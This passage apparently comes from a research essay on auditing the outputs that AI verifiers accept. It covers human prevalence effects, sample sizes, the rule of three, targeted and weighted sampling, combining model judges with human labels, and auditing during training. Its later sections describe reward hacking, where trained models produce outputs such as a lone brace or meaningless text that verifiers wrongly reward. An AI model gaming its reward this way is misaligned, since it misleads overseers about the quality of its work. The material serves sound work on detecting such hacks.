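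Asking for probabilities reduced misses when researchers combined the answers of nine people. If all nine think a cell is 40% likely to be cancerous, they will all answer "no" to a yes-or-no question, but their average probability will still show their doubt. When 20% of the cells in the feedback were cancerous, groups that answered yes or no missed 28% of cancerous cells, and groups that gave probabilities missed far fewer.

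The probabilities were still too low, so the team recalibrated them using the test images. The method converts a probability *p* to log-odds and adjusts it with two numbers, α and β:

ln(f/(1 − f)) = α ln(p/(1 − p)) + β.

Here *f* is the corrected probability, and the team chose α and β to fit the known answers. Correcting each person's ratings separately raised individuals' miss rate to 58% in the 20% condition. In one set of group averages of these corrected ratings, about three-quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% showed cancerous cells. A second correction, applied to the group averages, cut misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%.

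That is a very good result, but false alarms would be a bigger problem in an audit of accepted outputs. If 1% of outputs were wrong and the error rates stayed the same, the group would raise about 30 false alarms for every nine faults it caught. Fitting the correction would also require enough known faults of the right kind.

In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, telling people after each answer whether they were right made the threshold shift larger instead of correcting it, presumably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, found the same with 25 novices and 21 laboratory professionals. When the share of cancerous cells fell from 50% to 20%, both groups raised their thresholds with feedback but did not reliably do so without it. The professionals' shift was smaller.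 A high threshold also carried over from a round with feedback to the next round without it, even though half of the cells in the second round were cancerous.

### Planting known faults

Another way to make faults seem more common is to plant them in the work. Many countries require this in airports, where software adds images of guns or explosives to the X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. The main purpose is to train screeners and monitor their performance.

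*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays with a planted T to 250 ordinary ones raised the share of Ts the students found in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

The benefit did not extend to targets that weren't planted. Students searching for either a T or an O got no better at finding one letter when the planted displays contained only the other. In a version with eye-tracking, four-fifths of the planted targets were the same kind. The catch rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, but the students didn't examine more items. They looked first at items that resembled the more common planted target. Another experiment suggested that planting works by making targets seem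 more common, rather than through the feedback alone.

Planting copies of known reward hacks may make auditors better at spotting those hacks but no better at spotting new ones. Planting simple slips could help even less, because models' own errors are often misunderstandings of the task. Mixing in outputs that the verifier rejected also hides its verdicts from auditors, but this method has the same weakness if the rejected outputs contain different kinds of faults from the accepted ones.

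Planting may also cause more false alarms than Becker and colleagues found, because the T and L in their task are hard to confuse. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare targets, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. According to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, paying more for some targets than for others can also help, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

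### Pictures, text and code

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people inspecting images. The experiments by Wolfe, Epping, Becker, Lyu and their colleagues used blood cells, baggage or letters on a screen, and the vigilance studies used mammograms, radar and X-rays. We are extrapolating when we apply their results to auditors who read answers, code or transcripts of an agent's work. The reasoning about thresholds should still apply, because it depends on how often people expect faults rather than what the faults look like. The remedies are less certain to work, particularly planted faults, which seem to help by guiding where people look.

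Lijo tested how expectations affect the checking of text, but with AI reviewers instead of people. A model checked short briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. When given the true rate, it let none through. This shows that a false belief about the error rate can make a reviewer miss errors in written work, though people might respond less drastically.

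An experiment by Levari and colleagues, which Lyu and colleagues describe, found the opposite of the usual prevalence effect. Participants judged whether written scientific proposals were ethical, and as clearly unethical proposals became rarer, they judged more of the ambiguous ones unethical. They had no feedback and no exact standard, so they may have widened their idea of "unethical" to keep finding examples. *Hip fracture or not* reports a similar reversal among novices reading X-rays, who said "fracture" more readily when fractures were rare, while experts showed the usual effect.

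Whether auditors miss failures or reject too many answers may depend on what they have to judge. An auditor checking whether a program meets an exact specification is more like a baggage screener and will probably miss rare faults. But an auditor deciding whether an answer is misleading or badly argued may start rejecting borderline answers once the clear failures are gone, which would make the verifier look worse than it is.

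## How many outputs should be audited, and which ones?

Even an auditor who would recognise every failure can't find one that isn't in the sample. Let *f* be the share of accepted outputs that are wrong and *c* the conditional catch rate. An auditor who reads one accepted output at random then finds a failure with probability *fc*. After *n* random audits, the probability of having found at least one is

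1 − (1 − fc)ⁿ.

Suppose that 0.1% of accepted outputs are wrong and an auditor reads 1,000 of them. If the auditor catches every error they read, the audit has a 63% chance of finding at least one. If they catch only half, the chance falls to 39%, so the audit will probably find nothing, even though a million accepted outputs would contain about 1,000 errors. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, an auditor who catches every error would have to read about 3,000 outputs, and one who catches half would have to read about 6,000.

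An auditor with an average catch rate of 50% may be catching every obvious failure and no subtle ones. In that case, auditing a larger sample will find more obvious failures but still no subtle ones.

### What a clean audit rules out

Suppose an auditor reads *n* outputs and rejects none. The usual 95% upper limit is the highest value of *fc* that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean result:

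(1 − fc)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − fc) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *fc* is small, ln(1 − fc) is close to −fc, so

fc ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 1,000 clean audits, *fc* is probably below 0.3%. But people usually want to know *f*, and the upper limit on *f* depends on how good the auditor is.

| Conditional catch rate | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures possible in a million accepted outputs |
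|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 50% | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 30% | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10% | 3% | 30,000 |
| 0% | None | Any number |

A developer who reports "no failures in 1,000 audits, so fewer than 0.3%" assumes that the auditor catches every failure. If nobody has measured the conditional catch rate, an audit that finds no failures puts no upper bound on the failure rate.

Many published audits are too small to rule out rare failures. Two researchers labelled 50 findings for *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, but their sample did not include the study's one known false accept. Even if they would have recognised every false accept, the rule of three implies that a sample of this size can't rule out false accepts in up to about 6% of all findings.

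The rule applies only to the collection the sample came from. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* gives the same warning about its own tests of verifiers, where a false-accept rate of zero applies only to the cases the team generated, not to everything a model might write.

### Looking where failures are likely

Auditors can find failures faster by starting with suspicious outputs. If a group contains a known share of all failures, its failure rate is

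f × (share of failures in the group) / (share of outputs in the group).

Suppose 0.1% of accepted outputs are failures, and 5% of the accepted outputs contain 60% of those failures. The failure rate in that group is 0.1% × 60/5 = 1.2%, twelve times the overall rate. An auditor who catches half of the failures they read has a 99.8% chance of finding at least one failure in 1,000 outputs from the group, compared with 39% in 1,000 random accepted outputs.

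There are several ways to choose the suspicious group, and each has a gap.

| Outputs to audit first | Why failures may be common there | What this misses |
|---|---|---|
| Those on which model judges disagree | At least one judge must be wrong | Errors that every judge accepts |
| Those the verifier accepted with low confidence | Verifiers are often less sure when they are wrong | Errors accepted with high confidence |
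| Those with unusually high reward | A reward hack may score better than honest work | Hacks that earn an ordinary reward |
| Those showing new behaviour | Training may have just discovered a hack | Errors the model has made from the start |

All four methods miss errors that look ordinary and that every judge confidently accepts. These errors most need a human audit, and they do occur, since all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong about the same 51 items.

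*Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) tested how well a model's confidence identifies its errors. Three small open models solved mathematics problems and then judged their own answers. One method ranked the answers by the probability that the model would reply YES when asked if its answer was right. The other ranked them with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations for answers known to be right or wrong. When reviewers could read only the 5% of answers ranked most likely to be wrong, the probe's selection included 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than the first method's, with a median gain of 7.4.

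The probe may still have the same blind spot as the judge. Because a model's confidence in an answer usually matches whether the answer is correct, the training labels can't show whether the probe has learned to detect errors or only the model's uncertainty. If it detects only uncertainty, it will miss errors the model makes with high confidence.

Gulati and Wunder also give a simple formula for the error rate among the outputs that nobody reviews:

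f × (1 − share of failures selected) / (1 − share of outputs selected).

In the earlier example, the failure rate outside the suspicious group is 0.1% × 0.40/0.95 = 0.042%. Even very successful targeting leaves these outputs with about two-fifths of the original failure rate, and auditors learn nothing about them by reading the suspicious group.

### Keeping a random share

An audit needs to choose some outputs at random from the whole collection, or at least give every output some chance of selection, and record those chances. Otherwise, the auditors can't use the failures they find to estimate how many the collection contains.

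Suppose there are 100,000 accepted outputs, 100 of them wrong, and the auditors catch every wrong output they read. They audit 500 outputs from the suspicious 5% and 500 from the rest.

| | Suspicious outputs | All other outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Failures among them | 60 | 40 |
| Audits | 500 | 500 |
| Chance of selection | 10% | 0.53% |
| Failures found, on average | 6 | 0.21 |
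| Failures each one stands for | 10 | 190 |

The auditors find about six failures in 1,000 audits, a rate of 0.6%, which is six times the true rate. To correct for this, they weight each failure by one divided by its chance of selection, so a failure from the suspicious group counts as 10 and one from the rest counts as 190. On average, they find 6 failures in the suspicious group and 0.21 in the rest, so the estimated total is 6 × 10 + 0.21 × 190 ≈ 100, which matches the true number of failures.

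The estimate from a single round of auditing can still be far off. There is an 81% chance that the auditors will find no failures outside the suspicious group, in which case they will estimate about 60 failures in total. If they find one there, their estimate will be about 250. Auditing some outputs at random prevents a systematic error, but 500 random audits are too few to measure failures that occur 40 times in 95,000 outputs.

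Better model judges reduce the need for random sampling but don't remove it. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies how to rank models when a platform chooses which pairs people compare. It proves that unless the judge is perfect, the platform can't phase out random comparisons and still get reliable estimates at the usual rate of precision.

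### Finding failures and measuring their rate

The best sample for finding a failure is not the best one for estimating how common failures are. For estimation, the most precise way to divide a fixed number of audits is *Neyman allocation*, which gives each group a number of audits proportional to

(number of outputs in the group) × (standard deviation of correctness within it).

For a group with failure rate *f*, the standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). In the example above, Neyman allocation assigns about 218 of the 1,000 audits to the suspicious group and 782 to the rest. Auditors who only wanted to find a failure would assign all 1,000 to the suspicious group, while a plain random sample would put about 50 there. A thousand audits are enough to find such a failure, but even with the best allocation, the estimate of its rate is typically off by about 0.08 percentage points, nearly as much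 as the rate itself.

When errors are common, avoiding a bad division of audits among groups matters more than the choice of groups. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) grouped GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions by the model's stated confidence. With 200 human labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when the audits were split equally among groups and 2.46 when they were split in proportion to group size. A simple random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points. The equal split did badly because most answers fell into one or two groups, which then got too few audits.

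Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) show in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* that an accurate overall rate can hide many individual failures. A model's replies to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that leads to a harmful reply 1% of the time has a 95% chance of looking safe in five attempts. They gave two small models 5,694 prompts, first five times each and then 150 times. For one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe replies hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe reply rose from 771 to 1,554.

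They then tried to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail, using only the prompts' content and the results of the first five attempts. The 10% of prompts with the highest predicted risk included 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for a second model, Gemma 3n E4B. Choosing at random would have found 10%. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed worked almost as well for Qwen.

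These real gains, of about 2.5-fold and twofold, are much smaller than the invented twelvefold gain above. A model judge decided which replies were unsafe, and it agreed with a human reader on only 80% of a sample of 200. Some of the hidden failures are probably replies the judge wrongly marked unsafe, and harmful replies it missed aren't counted.

### Combining model verdicts with human labels

Models can also help with estimation by reducing the number of human labels needed. In a two-stage design, a model judges every output, and people then judge a random sample. *Prediction-powered estimation* combines the results by starting with the model's acceptance rate and subtracting its average error on the sample:

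estimated accuracy = model's acceptance rate − average of (model's verdict − human verdict),

where accepting counts as 1 and rejecting as 0.

Say a judge accepts 90% of 10,000 outputs. People check another 500 and find that the judge accepted 30 wrong outputs and rejected five right ones. The judge overstates accuracy by (30 − 5)/500 = 5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 85%. The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this estimate a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. The 500 human labels alone would give a standard error of 1.6 points, and people would have to check nearly 900 outputs to get it down to 1.2 without the judge.

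This saving disappears when the audit covers only outputs that the same judge accepted, because the judge's verdict is then always 1 and the formula reduces to the share of outputs that people accept. To save labels in that case, auditors need a signal that varies among the accepted outputs, such as a second judge's score.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same idea to plan how many human reviews a study needs. Let *n\** be the number of reviews needed without a model, *N* the number of outputs the model rates, and R² the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings predict. Kim's formula can be rearranged to give the number of human reviews as

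n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n\* − R²).

If an audit would need 200 human reviews without a model, the model rates 2,000 outputs and R² is 0.7, then 65 human reviews are enough. More model ratings soon stop helping, because the audit always needs at least n\*(1 − R²) human reviews, where n is the number needed without the model. That minimum is 60 here, and it would be 180 if R² were 0.1.

Kim also finds that reviewing more of the kinds of output where the model predicts people poorly reduces the number of reviews needed by up to 12.9% in the cases examined. But the plan depends on a pilot study to estimate R², and a pilot that overestimates it will lead to too few human reviews.

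Using human labels only to calibrate a judge can be much less efficient. In this approach, people measure the share *s* of right answers that the judge accepts and the share *α* of wrong answers that it accepts. If the judge accepts a share *q* of all answers, the corrected accuracy is

(q − α) / (s − α).

Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers. They compared using human labels to correct those judgments with having humans audit the answers directly. On text questions, the correction would have needed fewer human labels than the direct audit for only six of the 56 pairs of models. On questions with images, it saved no human labels.

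An accurate judge can still be of little use. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many human labels as a direct audit. GPT-5.5 was right on about 81% of the questions, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored nearly as well without catching any errors. The comparison also understates the effort of using a judge, because it leaves out the work of finding enough wrong answers to measure *α*.

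Prediction-powered estimation would have been safer with the same judge. Its variance formula implies that it would have needed between 14% fewer and 2% more labels than a direct audit. Refined versions, including the one by Sargent and colleagues, give less weight to a judge that predicts human labels poorly, so a useless judge does little harm.

### Adjusting the audit as results come in

An adaptive audit uses the labels collected so far to decide which outputs people should read next. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each output's chance of being audited depends on how unpredictable the human verdict seems. Every output keeps a minimum chance of selection, and the method weights each label according to that output's chance of selection. In a test on Chatbot Arena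 data, the method needed about 870 human labels to measure how often a model judge agreed with people, while the next best method needed about 1,100.

Gao and colleagues also simulated a shared blind spot by making all three model judges misleading on the same 8% of items. The method's intervals still contained the true rate at the stated rate of coverage. They remain valid even when the judges are inaccurate or correlated because items are selected at random with known probabilities, though bad judges make the audit less efficient.

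Auditing the items on which the judges disagreed gave markedly less precise estimates than choosing items uniformly. Judges can disagree about items that people find easy and agree about items that people find hard, so their disagreement is a poor guide to where a human label will be informative. Disagreement may still be a good way to find failures quickly.

The guarantee is also less helpful for rare failures. The 870 labels gave an interval ten percentage points wide, which is too wide to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 1%.

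People who watch an audit's results as they arrive may stop when the numbers happen to look good. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated 200 audits and recalculated an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every task. The interval contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5% of the audits. An *anytime-valid* interval, which is wider to allow for repeated looks and stopping at any point, did so in 99.5%.

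### When the human label is wrong

All these methods treat the human label as correct. Gao and colleagues assume noise-free labels, Kim treats human ratings as the gold standard, and the main analysis by Choi and colleagues uses the benchmark's answer key in place of human auditors. If people had shared the judges' mistakes on the 8% of items in Gao and colleagues' simulation, the method would have counted those mistakes as correct, and more labels would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong number.

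In an appendix, Choi and colleagues work out what happens when the auditor makes mistakes. In the terms used here, if the auditor wrongly rejects a share *a* of right outputs, the share of outputs the auditor rejects is

r = fc + a(1 − f).

Suppose again that 0.1% of accepted outputs are wrong and the auditor catches half of them. If the auditor never rejects a right output, the measured failure rate is 0.05%, half the true rate. If the auditor also wrongly rejects 1% of right outputs, the measured rate rises to about 1.05%, about ten times the true rate, and nearly all the reported failures are false alarms.

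If *a* and *c* are known, the auditors can recover the true rate:

f = (r − a) / (c − a).

This works poorly for rare failures because a small error in *a* greatly changes the result. In the example, if the auditors believe *a* is 0.9% when it is 1%, the corrected failure rate is 0.3% instead of 0.1%. It is usually better to have a second expert check each rejection, since there are only about ten in 1,000 audits. The second check removes most false alarms but can't recover failures the first auditor accepted.

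The correction must also use the auditor's catch rate on errors the verifier missed, measured with failures as rare as in the real audit. In the worked example at the start, an auditor caught 80% of all wrong outputs but could catch as few as 30% of the ones the verifier had missed. If 1% of accepted outputs are wrong, an auditor who catches 30% of them will report an error rate of 0.3%. Dividing by 30% gives the true 1%, while dividing by 80% gives only about 0.4%.

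### Why one audit is not enough during training

A verifier's error rates depend on the outputs it receives, and training changes those outputs. Gupta and Joshi note that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs. In one study they review, a verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Gupta and Joshi think audits of fixed sets may understate how often a model in training finds verifier errors it can exploit, though nobody has measured this directly.

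A judge's error rates measured on one model can also be badly wrong for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions. One judge was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones for the second model than for the first (s − α was 0.38 versus 0.09). Using one set of error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. In a partly simulated test with four AI agents, Ameur and colleagues found that reused error rates never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts, while fresh random audits kept the bias below 0.3 percentage points. A model late in training may differ from its earlier versions as much as these models differ from each other.

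*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a verifier that did well on a fixed test but failed when used in training. For about 450 training steps, its rewards stayed close to the verdicts of a stronger model, GPT-4o. Then they diverged, and the trained model's accuracy fell. The model had learned to produce outputs that the verifier wrongly accepted, such as a single character (an opening brace, for example) or a long run of meaningless text. A human auditor would have rejected these outputs, but an audit before training would not have included them.

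Spreading audits over training can make them much more likely to find a hack. For example, a hack might appear in 0.01% of outputs at the first of ten checkpoints and double at each one, reaching about 5% at the last. An auditor who catches half of the cases they read has only a 5% chance of finding it by reading 1,000 outputs at the first checkpoint. Reading 100 outputs at each of the ten checkpoints raises that chance to over 99%. However, the chance of finding it by the seventh checkpoint is still just under half, so much of the training may already have rewarded the hack. Adding a targeted search for new behaviour could find it sooner.

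Some developers already audit repeatedly. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's technical report on two models, describes regular checks of the agents' work throughout training, because the agents may find shortcuts that the team missed when it screened the tasks. The share of work with a confirmed reward hack stayed below 2%. As with a clean audit, this figure is a limit on *fc*, because it excludes hacks that the checks didn't recognise.

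Auditors who learn a verifier's common mistakes early in training may be able to keep looking for the same ones later. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak verifier made more mistakes as training went on, but the mix of mistakes that the panel of frontier models caught hardly changed. The most common mistake was giving credit for a requirement with several parts when the answer met only one of them.

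Auditors who find a hack also need to know when it began, so that developers can return to an earlier version of the model. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* warns that comparing only the start and end of training shows when a hack has become obvious, not when it first appeared. When the paper's AI agent succeeded, it sampled widely, identified a suspicious pattern, and narrowed down the interval in which the pattern emerged. The paper suggests people can do the same. Even an auditor who recognises every case of a hack can't rule it out by reading 1,000 outputs from an early checkpoint. Finding no cases shows only that the hack probably occurred in fewer than 0.3% of that checkpoint's outputs. If the hack leaves a telltale phrase, auditors can instead search every saved output for it.
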